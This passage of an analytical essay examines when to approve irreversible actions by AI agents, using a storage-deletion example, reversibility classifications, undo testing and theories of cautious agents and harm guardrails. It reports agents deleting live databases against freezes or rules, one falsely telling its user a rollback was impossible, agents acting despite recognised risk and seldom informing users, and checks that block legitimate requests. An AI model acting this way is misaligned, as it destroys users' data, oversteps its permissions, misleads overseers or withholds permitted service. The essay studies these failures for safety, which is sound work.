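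Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent should depart from its usual course only if the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the relevant error. Otherwise it should gather more evidence. If the engineer's best estimate of *e* is 1%, deletion has a predicted advantage of 1.22. If she were sure that the estimate was within one percentage point of the truth, the error would be at most 0.78, and she could approve the deletion. If the estimate could be off by two points, the error could be as large as 1.56, and she should check further first, although failing this test does not show that deletion is harmful.

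Zhu and colleagues tried the rule on three benchmarks of agents' ability to call software tools. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63% of the time on its own and 51% when it always followed its world model. It succeeded 92% of the time when it followed the world model only if the predicted advantage passed the test. The calibrated version of the test depends on new requests resembling the ones used to set the bound, and an unusual deletion may not resemble them.

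There is a proof that an observer who only watches an agent work may be unable to tell whether its failures come from its world model or from the way it chooses actions. The world model may be right about every action the agent has taken and wrong about one it has never tried. A flawless record of archiving files is therefore little evidence of what will happen when the agent deletes them.

### Forecasts that expected too little

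Not all forecasts are too optimistic. In one study by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicted when other people would finish a task and overestimated how long it would take. An approver is also an observer of someone else's plan, so she may be too pessimistic about it even when its author is too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that studies of US regulations, based on fairly small samples, found many errors in regulators' forecasts of costs and benefits but no systematic bias in either direction.

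Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it slightly.

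| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
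| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

These misses are correlated. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, and that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, so a single mistake made many forecasts too low. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or national income.

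Other scorings are more mixed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that their own scenario for rapid AI development had overestimated progress. Measured progress was about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

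The planning fallacy is about people forecasting their own work, whereas most of Todd's forecasters were predicting other people's. Expecting too little progress can also make someone too optimistic about a plan. For example, the engineer might keep the archive on an old server because she thinks few attackers have the skill to break in. If AI gives many more people that skill within the 90 days, the reversible plan will be riskier than she thought.

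### When optimism favours the reversible plan

If forecasts are optimistic, plans are worth less than predicted, but that doesn't by itself favour the reversible one. Suppose an agent forecasts a value of 10 for deleting records and 8 for archiving them, and has overestimated both by 3. Their true values are 7 and 5, so deletion is still better. If it has overestimated both by 9, their true values are 1 and −1. Refusing both plans is then better than archiving, but deletion is still the best of the three options. An engineer who knows only that planners are optimistic therefore has a reason to approve fewer plans, but not yet a reason to prefer reversible ones.

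The ranking of plans can change if someone can act when a plan turns out worse than forecast. Suppose a dam is expected to cost 100 and be worth 120. After spending 60, the builders learn that finishing it will cost another 90, not the 40 they had expected. The total of 150 is more than the dam is worth, but they should still finish it, because they would spend 90 to get 120. In this case, the right to stop is worth nothing to them. If finishing would cost another 200, they would save 80 by stopping, because the dam is worth only 120.

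The right to stop a project is therefore useful mainly against very large overruns, which are much more common when the distribution of overruns has a thick tail. It is also worth more when a half-finished project has some value, as a solar farm does because it can already produce electricity, unlike a half-finished dam, which holds back no water. But Flyvbjerg's figures suggest that solar farms seldom overrun badly, so there may be less need to stop the projects that are easiest to stop.

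Optimism is also a reason to prefer the reversible plan when it hides a severe loss. If the agent overestimates storage costs, the company saves less than it expected, and restoring the records would not recover the difference. If the agent underestimates the chance that somebody will need the records, deletion exposes the company to a loss of 100 that the archive could mostly prevent. A planner might leave such a loss out of a forecast because, like the students, it hardly thought about obstacles. A record of overestimated savings would not show that the agent makes this more serious mistake, so the engineer should separately check how often it has wrongly said that nobody would need something.

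## Mistakes about what can be undone

When the storage agent says that archiving the records is reversible, it is predicting that the archive will contain a complete copy, that the restore command will work and that the engineer will have permission to run it. These predictions come from the same world model as the claim that nobody will need the records, so an engineer who distrusts that claim should distrust them too.

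Whether an action can be undone is easy to misjudge because it depends on details of the system. Suppose an agent opens a transaction (a group of database commands that it can cancel together), deletes a table and then cancels the transaction. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran this sequence on four database programs. Cancelling the transaction restored the table in PostgreSQL and SQLite but not in MySQL or MariaDB, which finalise the open transaction before deleting a table.

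The numerical example assumed that restoring the records always works if someone notices the error in time. From here on, *d* is the chance that someone notices in time and the restoration works. A failed restoration leaves the company at −100. If someone notices 80% of errors in time but only three quarters of restorations work, *d* is 0.6, and the error rate at which the archive becomes the better plan rises from 2.6% to 3.4%.

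### Three deletions

In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) counts the case as real data loss. According to the first-hand accounts that Kaya and colleagues cite, however, the platform's rollback restored the data after the agent had told the founder that a rollback was impossible. If he had believed the agent, he might not have used the rollback. Wrongly calling an action permanent can therefore lower *d* too.

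The second case went wrong in the other direction. In February 2026 an agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran a command that destroys everything listed in a configuration record, and the record was out of date. The command deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots, which were the obvious means of recovery. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

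The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 had the same weakness, because the volume that the agent deleted also held the backups. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), the agent afterwards quoted a standing rule against running unrequested irreversible Git commands and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Such an explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But Kaya and colleagues point out that in all three cases the instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that it could not reach. An approver should ask whether there is a backup and who can delete it.

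A larger collection of cases gives a rough estimate of *d*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data. Where they showed whether users noticed the harm, 83% of cases were noticed immediately. If noticing and recovery were independent, these figures would put *d* at about 0.5. The true figure is probably higher, since people who recover a file with one command seldom write about it.

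Some users relied on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, to undo changes. Zhong and colleagues explain that Git can't undo everything. It misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi tried to make such assumptions explicit before an agent acts. *Can You Undo It?* sorts actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

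| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1 | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action that compensates at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure | Never act on its own authority |

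Their draft registry applies these classes to 536 tools that agents can call. It puts 333 in R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 in R4. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, agreeing with the registry on 75, judging 67 to be less reversible and judging six to be more reversible. The largest disagreement was over R1, where an agent may act before telling anyone. Of the 31 tools that the registry placed in R1, Sufi moved 30 to less reversible classes.

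Neither set of labels is known to be right, so the 51% match rate does not measure accuracy. Sufi was also a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Still, two careful attempts to apply the same definitions produced very different labels, which is a reason not to treat any label as settled. Labels based on the tools' own descriptions differed from the registry for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 of these, the description-based labels would have let the agent proceed where the registry required it to ask.

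Waghmare and Sufi then tested undo procedures. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the other person's work every time. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

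The database tests had a similar result. If an agent creates a table and someone adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database exactly to its original state but destroys the new row. Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file as an exactly reversible pair, which is true only if nobody uses the file in between. A test that compares the system before and after would count the deletion as a successful reversal, even though it loses someone's work.

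The registry classed a Git *commit*, which records a new version, as R1 because a standard command can undo it. That was true of ordinary commits, but there were two exceptions. If the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

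Whether an unsaved draft could be recovered after closing its browser tab depended on the browser and the type of editor. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. Waghmare and Sufi tested only a few configurations, so these results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

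The classification did not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted the requests each rule would have triggered. A simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have triggered 1,895, and their classification would have triggered 1,904. In 29 recorded attacks, their classification caught the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating web access as a possible leak, so they are of little help to an approver judging whether a deletion can be undone.

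Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command does not by itself justify letting an agent act alone. They require a saved state, the authority to write it back, a verified recovery path, protection for later work, and no irreversible outside effects. For the archive, someone should have successfully restored a batch from it, and restoring must not overwrite anything customers have changed since. The agent also must not have emailed customers to say their data is gone.

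### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that searches for a way to undo an action, which gives the engineer something to inspect that a "reversible" label does not. For each tool that changes something, a person first writes down which other tool reverses or compensates for it. Before the agent uses such a tool, the system searches these relations for a sequence of calls that would reverse or compensate for the change.

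Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the relation. A compensating step scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the fraction of value that compensation fails to recover, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.8. With *w* at 0.95, for example, a cancellation that loses 10% of the value scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails.

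A simpler alternative is to ask a language model whether an action is reversible. One prompt that Kang and colleagues publish requires the answer "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE", and any other answer blocks the call. An engineer can read POLAR's sequence and try it on a copy of the system, which she cannot do with a one-word answer. POLAR does not run this test itself, and its relations may be wrong. If the person who wrote them recorded that one tool reverses another but forgot that the reversing tool also sends an email, POLAR may approve an action that nobody can fully undo.

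Kang and colleagues did not measure how often either method misjudges an action, so their experiment gives no error rate for either. They measured how well agents completed simulated customer-service tasks. Nor did the experiment use the one-word prompt. It used a critic that normally made two calls to a language model and also saw what had happened so far. Three of the 18 combinations of model and task show how much the results varied:

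| Task and agent's model | No check | Language-model critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Airline, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Retail, gpt-oss-120B | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

POLAR scored higher than using no check in eight of the 18 combinations, and higher than the critic in eight. In the retail tasks it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. Kang and colleagues also tested an airline version that had no usable undo relations and so blocked almost every change. That version raised the average score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The gain may therefore have come from refusing more often rather than from recognising which actions were reversible.

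### Knowing a danger and acting on it

An agent can also know that a command is irreversible and run it anyway. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models in three ways on the same 328 risky situations. The models recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a short description of the situation, and 60% to 88% of the time when shown the full record of an agent's steps. They acted safely only 5% to 26% of the time when placed in the situation themselves.

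These rates do not describe ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues selected situations in which agents had already made mistakes. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The models are also old, but the gap persists in newer work. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks in which a fact about a person made an action harmful. When asked, the agents said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

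Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents and tested agents based on five current models in them. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the rebuilt system lacked the hazard identified in the report as the cause. In the Replit case, the hazard was a set of tests that used the live database. Current models wiped the database's records in about half of the sessions. They may have known that wiping a live database is dangerous without realising that running the tests would do it.

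Mistakes in steps that change something affect the result much more than mistakes in steps that only read. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed agents' attempts at customer-service and programming tasks. Each additional deviation in a state-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks, while deviations in other steps had little or no effect. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, a 92% cut lowers the odds from 4 to 1 to 0.32 to 1, which is a chance of about 24%.

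This supports focusing checks on the few steps that change something. But task success doesn't measure damage, since an agent that books the wrong seat and one that deletes the airline's records both fail the task.

### When nobody knows whether the undo works

In the storage example, doubt about the undo can matter as much as doubt about the forecast. If *d* is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the engineer should choose the archive only if the forecast has more than a 9.5% chance of being wrong, up from 2.6%. An engineer who thinks 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely, whatever the error rate, can use their average, 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 4%.

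If *e* could be anything up to 0.1 and *d* anything from 0 to 1, the permanent plan is better under maxmin, because its worst case is −1 and the archive's is −2.8. In the archive's worst case, the company pays for an undo that always fails, so the result is the same as when *d* was known to be 0. Refusing both plans is better still, at 0.

The engineer doesn't need to know *d* precisely to change this. The archive's worst case is −2.8 + 9.5*d*, where *d* is now the lowest value she considers plausible. It passes deletion's −1 when *d* is about 0.19 and refusal's 0 when *d* is about 0.29. Two successful trials of the whole process would be enough to reject values of 0.19 or less at the conventional 5% level, and three would be enough for 0.29. The trials must be independent and include noticing the error as well as restoring the records.

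### When the forecast and the undo fail together

Trials on an ordinary day can still give the wrong *d*, because the conditions that make the forecast likely to be wrong may also make the undo likely to fail. The archive's advantage over deletion is 95 times the average of *e* × *d*, minus the cost of keeping the archive when the forecast is right. If the undo tends to fail when the forecast is wrong, that average is lower than the average of *e* times the average of *d*, so multiplying the separate averages overstates the archive's advantage.

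Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent understands the company's systems and a 10% chance that it has confused them:

| Condition | Probability | *e* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent understands the systems | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Agent has confused the systems | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The average of *e* is 0.029 and the average of *d* is 0.82. If the engineer multiplies them, she gets 0.024, and the archive appears better than deletion by about 0.3. But the true average of *e* × *d* is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.0101, which makes deletion better by about 1.0. The two results differ because most wrong forecasts occur when the agent is confused, and the archive seldom helps then. The correct *d* for this calculation is 35%, the share of wrong forecasts for which the undo works.

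The deletions show several ways this can happen. At PocketOS the data and its backups shared a volume, and at DataTalks.Club one command could destroy both the database and its snapshots. The task itself can also connect the two failures. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models a set of database tasks, including one to free disk space. Agents often deleted the backup copy of the orders table because it was the easiest space to reclaim. Of 392 trials with permanent loss under default settings, 215 lost only that copy, in most cases because another task told the agent to remove everything missing from a list. Losing a backup does no visible damage at first, but the next mistake with the original will be permanent. The storage agent has the same incentive to delete an archive, since somebody has asked it to save space.

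*d* can also be high exactly when *e* is high. If a product recall makes the forecast wrong, thousands of customers will ask for their records at once and the company will notice immediately. The archive is then worth more than it would appear from the averages. The engineer should therefore estimate *d* separately for each of the main ways the forecast could fail.

### Testing the undo

The most direct remedy is to practise restoring data. Kaya and colleagues tested 22 scripted mistakes on four database programs, skipping any that did not apply to a given program. Without preparation, most of the mistakes permanently destroyed protected records, including 17 of the 21 that applied to PostgreSQL. With the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation, the records were recovered every time. Recovery was easier than it might otherwise be, because nobody had made legitimate changes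 between the backup and the mistake. Even so, restoring the data in MySQL and MariaDB did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

The timing of a test matters too. The database program ClickHouse lets users recover a deleted table for 480 seconds by default, and Kaya and colleagues tested recovery within seconds of each mistake. A company that usually takes an hour to notice a missing table would learn nothing useful from such a test. To estimate *d*, the engineer could set up a copy of the system in which the agent has confused two databases, then check whether staff notice and whether the archive is still there.

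A second remedy is to prevent the planner from removing the means of undoing its actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. Rejecting changes does not help if the agent has read a password, so the system asks permission before the agent can access sensitive files. The storage archive would offer similar protection if the agent could not delete it and the records expired only after someone had reviewed which programs had tried to read them.

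Independent checks help most when they do not repeat the planner's mistakes. Tang and colleagues had a separate copy of the agent's own language model criticise each proposed action, which raised the share of safe runs from 5–26% to 45–80%. Even the same model can therefore catch errors when it is used only to look for them, but it cannot supply facts that both copies lack, such as where the backups are. Wang and colleagues reviewed their rebuilt incidents with automatic checks and a model from a different vendor. This process rejected all eight faulty incidents but also 11 of the 18 sound ones, so an approver who adds an independent check should expect to lose some good plans.

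A warning can also give the agent the missing fact. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, in one case to 2%. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. An engineer who knows that the archive shares a disk with the live database should therefore say so in the agent's instructions, since a general reminder to be careful would probably help little.

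Being able to undo an action can make people and agents less careful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents working from incomplete information acted more readily when the action was reversible, and they seldom told the user. Of the 12 agents that acted in one condition, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Not telling the user lowers *d*, because the user is less likely to notice the error before the deadline.

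The engineer may relax in the same way. Suppose 4% of the agent's forecasts are wrong and a check by the engineer would reduce this to 2%. With *d* at 0.8 and no check, the archive is worth 6.7 and deletion 5.6. But if she would check a deletion and approve an archive without checking it, deletion is worth 7.8 before subtracting the cost of the check, and the archive is still worth 6.7. The company would then do better with deletion unless the check costs more than about 1.1.

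## How much extra weight to give irreversibility

So far the engineer has compared two plans with fixed payoffs and asked whether the chance of error is above a threshold. An approver who handles many plans may prefer to ask how much higher an irreversible plan's forecast payoff must be before she chooses it over a reversible one. This difference is the *irreversibility premium*.

### The premium

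Suppose deletion yields *G* instead of 10 if the forecast is right, and every other figure in the storage example stays the same. Deletion is then worth *G*(1 − *e*) − 100*e*, and it beats the archive when

*G* − 8 > 95*de* / (1 − *e*)

The right side, the premium, is the loss that a timely reversal prevents (95) times the chance that the reversal happens (*d*) times the odds that the forecast is wrong.

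| Chance of a wrong forecast, *e* | Premium, *d* = 0.8 | Premium, *d* = 0.5 | Premium, *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 19.0 | 11.9 | 4.8 |

In the original example, deletion is forecast to be worth 2 more than the archive. When *d* is 0.8, this difference covers the premium at error rates of 1% and 2% but not at 5%.

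The premium rises with *d* because the better the undo works, the more the company gives up by choosing a plan without one. If the undo never worked, the premium would be zero. The premium also rises in proportion to the loss that a reversal prevents, so a company can't sensibly set one figure for everything irreversible. A figure that suits customer records would be far too high for temporary files and far too low for the only copy of the accounts.

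A deletion that meets the premium is better than the archive, but both may be worse than refusing. With *d* at 0.8, the archive's expected value falls below 0, the value of refusing, when *e* is above 25%. When *e* is 30%, a deletion with a forecast benefit of 40.6 would match the archive, but each would be worth −1.6. The forecast benefit would have to be 42.9 for deletion to match refusing.

### Better estimates and added caution

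Suppose the agent gives its forecast a 1% chance of being wrong, but about 5% of its similar forecasts have failed. If the engineer uses 5% instead of 1%, the premium rises from 0.8 to 4.0 and she should archive the records. As with the break-even condition, expected value alone justifies the change.

Being unsure of *e* adds nothing further in a single choice if *d* is fixed. Each plan's expected value changes in a straight line with *e*, so only the average of *e* counts. If *e* is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, the premium is 4.0, the same as if she knew that *e* was 5%. She should average the error rates first and then work out the premium, because averaging the premiums gives too high a figure. For error rates of 0 and 40%, it would give 25 instead of 19. (If she faces many decisions with the same unknown *e*, her uncertainty does matter, since the early results tell her about the later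 ones.)

Any premium above this amount reflects ambiguity aversion. When the engineer gives her 1% model a weight of 0.9 and her 10% model a weight of 0.1, the average of *e* is 1.9% and the premium is 1.5. Under maxmin, which uses only the less favourable model, the premium is 8.4. Someone who thinks ambiguity aversion irrational would leave out the additional 6.9. If the engineer states the 1.5 and the 6.9 separately, the planner can see whether to send her better data or argue with her principles.

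### Estimating the error rate from a record

The simplest estimate of *e* starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. If *n* comparable forecasts have all proved right, Bayes' rule weights each value of *e* by (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the chance of such a record. The average of *e* is then

1 / (*n* + 2)

With *s* failures among the *n* cases, the probability of error is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a clean record the odds of error are 1 to *n* + 1, so with *d* at 0.8 the premium is 76/(*n* + 1). The premium is 76 when the agent has no record, falls to 6.9 after ten clean cases, and reaches 2 after 37, when the plans tie. The engineer therefore needs 38 clean cases before the permanent plan is the better choice. If one of the cases was a failure, she needs 77 cases in total.

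Under maxmin, she needs about 116 clean cases if she drops only the error rates that the record rejects at the 5% level, which is about three times the 38 she needs under the uniform prior. But the figure of 38 depends on that prior, which treats a planner who is usually wrong as no less likely than one who is usually right. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to error rates near 0 and 1 and cuts the requirement to 19. Unreported failures raise the requirement. If the company hears of only half of the failures, she needs about twice as many clean cases.

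The method becomes impractical for rare disasters because the number of clean cases required grows in proportion to the loss. If a timely reversal would prevent a loss of 9,500 instead of 95, the engineer needs 3,800 clean cases. Few companies have that many comparable cases, and with fewer, the answer depends mostly on the prior.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how little a clean record says about a rare harm. The paper concerns tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output, but the arithmetic applies to any series of independent trials. Take two hypotheses, that the harm rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*. A clean run of *n* trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

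[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, 138 clean trials halve those odds. If *p* is one in 1,000, 520 clean trials reduce them by only 23%, and it takes nearly 1,400 to halve them. If *p* is one in 10,000, one harmful output in 520 trials provides about 26 times as much evidence as 520 clean trials.

Besides running more trials, the engineer can choose better tests. Kaur shows that a test's value depends on how differently safe and dangerous systems behave in it. Suppose a procedure causes a dangerous system to do harm 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One run without harm is then worth about 4,400 ordinary trials at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The engineer could learn more by putting the agent in a copy of the system where two databases are easy to confuse than by watching another hundred routine deletions, provided that careful agents confuse the databases less often than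 careless ones.

Comparable cases are hard to find for an unfamiliar plan. A thousand successful deletions of temporary files are weak evidence about the first deletion of customer records. The agent's own choices can also make its record look better than it should. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic theory of learning with wrong models to AI systems. It describes how an agent with a flawed world model can act in ways that produce data consistent with that model, so that the flaw survives any amount of experience. For example, a storage agent that believed old records were worthless, and had deleted only private customers' records, could complete a thousand deletions without a problem because it had never deleted the records of a business customer who later needed them for an audit. The engineer should count only cases that could have revealed the error she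 fears.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the evidence needed to tell reliably which of two plans is better grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so halving the difference quadruples the evidence needed. But choosing wrongly between nearly equal plans loses little on average, so near the break-even point she can usually stop testing and choose.

### Choosing how cautious to be

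An engineer who does want extra caution has to choose how much. Under the multiplier rule, which lets an imaginary opponent distort her reference model subject to a penalty, the amount depends on *k*, and few people have intuitions about *k*. Hansen and Sargent instead ask how easily the available data would expose the distortion. Suppose she sees a record of *n* cases that is equally likely to come from the reference model or the distorted one, and she guesses whichever fits better. The *detection-error probability* is the probability that she guesses wrong. It is 50% if the models are identical and close to 0 if the data clearly separate them.

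The table applies this to a record of 50 cases, with *e* at 1% and *d* at 0.8 in the reference model. The third column gives the chance of error when the opponent distorts the original deletion plan.

| *k* | Premium | Distorted chance of error | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no distortion | 0.8 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.9% | 31% |
| 70 | 2.0 | 4.6% | 20% |
| 50 | 3.1 | 8.4% | 8% |
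| 30 | 10.0 | 28% | below 0.1% |
| 20 | no promise is enough | 71% | practically 0 |

If the engineer wants to guard only against models that she would confuse with her own at least 10% of the time, she should set *k* at about 54. The premium is then about 2.7, so she archives the records. The bottom row shows why she needs a limit like this. When *k* is below about 22, archiving beats deletion however large the gain from deletion, because the opponent can always make the loss of 100 likely enough to outweigh it. But the model she would be guarding against has a 71% error rate, and a handful of past cases would refute it.

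A longer record makes distortions easier to spot, so the same 10% standard gives a higher *k* and less caution. For rare disasters and unfamiliar plans, though, there is no useful record to test the models against, so neither this method nor the estimate of *e* works.

She could instead follow Ellsberg's proposal and give a weight ε to the worst case and the rest to her best estimate. Her choice of worst case then matters more than her choice of ε. With a best estimate of 2% and a worst case of 10%, she needed an ε of about 7% to prefer the archive. If in the worst case the forecast is certainly wrong but the undo still works 80% of the time, an ε of 0.6% is enough. If the undo certainly fails too, both plans end at −100 in the worst case, so no ε below 100% changes their order.

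A *plausibility cut-off* drops the theories that she finds too improbable and judges each plan by the worst of the rest. Suppose she has three theories:

| Theory | Probability | Chance that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The records belong to private customers | 89% | 1% |
| They belong to businesses | 10% | 10% |
| A product recall is coming | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of error is about 2.5%, which gives a premium of 1.9. If she keeps only the first theory the premium is 0.8, with the first two it is 8.4, and with all three it is 114. A lax cut-off gives a lower premium than the plain average because it ignores theories that the average counts. Under a strict one, the premium is set by a theory she gives a 1% chance. Two proposals for cautious AI systems use cut-offs of this kind, and both include theorems about what the cut-off achieves.

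### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from numerical rewards. The agent starts with a countable set of world models, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It judges each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, then follows the plan that does best. With the engineer's three theories, an agent with β at 95% would keep the first two, and one with β at 99.5% would keep all three.

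Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a *mentor*, a human or a policy known to be safe, that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

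The main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever brings E about for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world model. The proof uses a twin of the true model that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. The number *c* is the twin's initial probability divided by that of the true model. Because the two models make the same predictions until E happens, no evidence before then can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent consults. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

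If *w* and *c* are both 0.1, for example, β must be at least 99.95% to keep the probability below 5%. The theorem applies even to consequences that nobody has listed, because nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it. But the agent's set of models must include the true model and each twin, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical way to compute the agent's beliefs when that set is rich.

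They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of it asking for help falls towards zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half of the time.

The theorem protects against *unprecedented* events, which are different from irreversible ones. If the mentor has deleted a thousand batches of records, deletion has precedent, so the agent may delete the next batch even if nobody could restore it. Deleting records that the forgotten fraud program reads would still be unprecedented, but the agent usually gives the twin of such a specific event a lower initial probability, so ruling the event out takes a higher β. Moving records to a new kind of archive is unprecedented and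 easy to undo, yet a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid it or ask. The extra weight for irreversibility depends on both the novelty of an action, which is a reason to distrust the forecast, and its permanence, which determines how much harm a wrong forecast does.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail for another system's actions. The guardrail estimates an action's probability of harm under many theories and blocks the action if a cautious estimate exceeds a limit. *Harm* can be any event that either happens or doesn't.

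Their more general result ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Let δ be the risk of failure that the user accepts. If α is below δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm given by any kept theory is never below the true probability, however long the system runs.

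With an α of 0.05, the engineer would keep her first two theories, and the bound on *e* would be 10%. But if she thinks the true theory may have started with a probability of only 1%, and she wants a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.0005. She then also has to keep the recall theory, which raises the bound to 60%, and she will block almost any deletion.

A second result applies to independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which in her case is the business theory. After enough data, the theory chosen this way will not understate the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

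Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a game. In each episode a program chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and any reward above a limit caused an "explosion" that ended the episode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the program caused few explosions but earned little. Explosions were frequent with α near 1, because the guardrail rejected little. At values in between, the results resembled those of a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This small test gives no sign that a moderate cut-off reliably improves on a good average. The paper leaves open how to limit overcaution.

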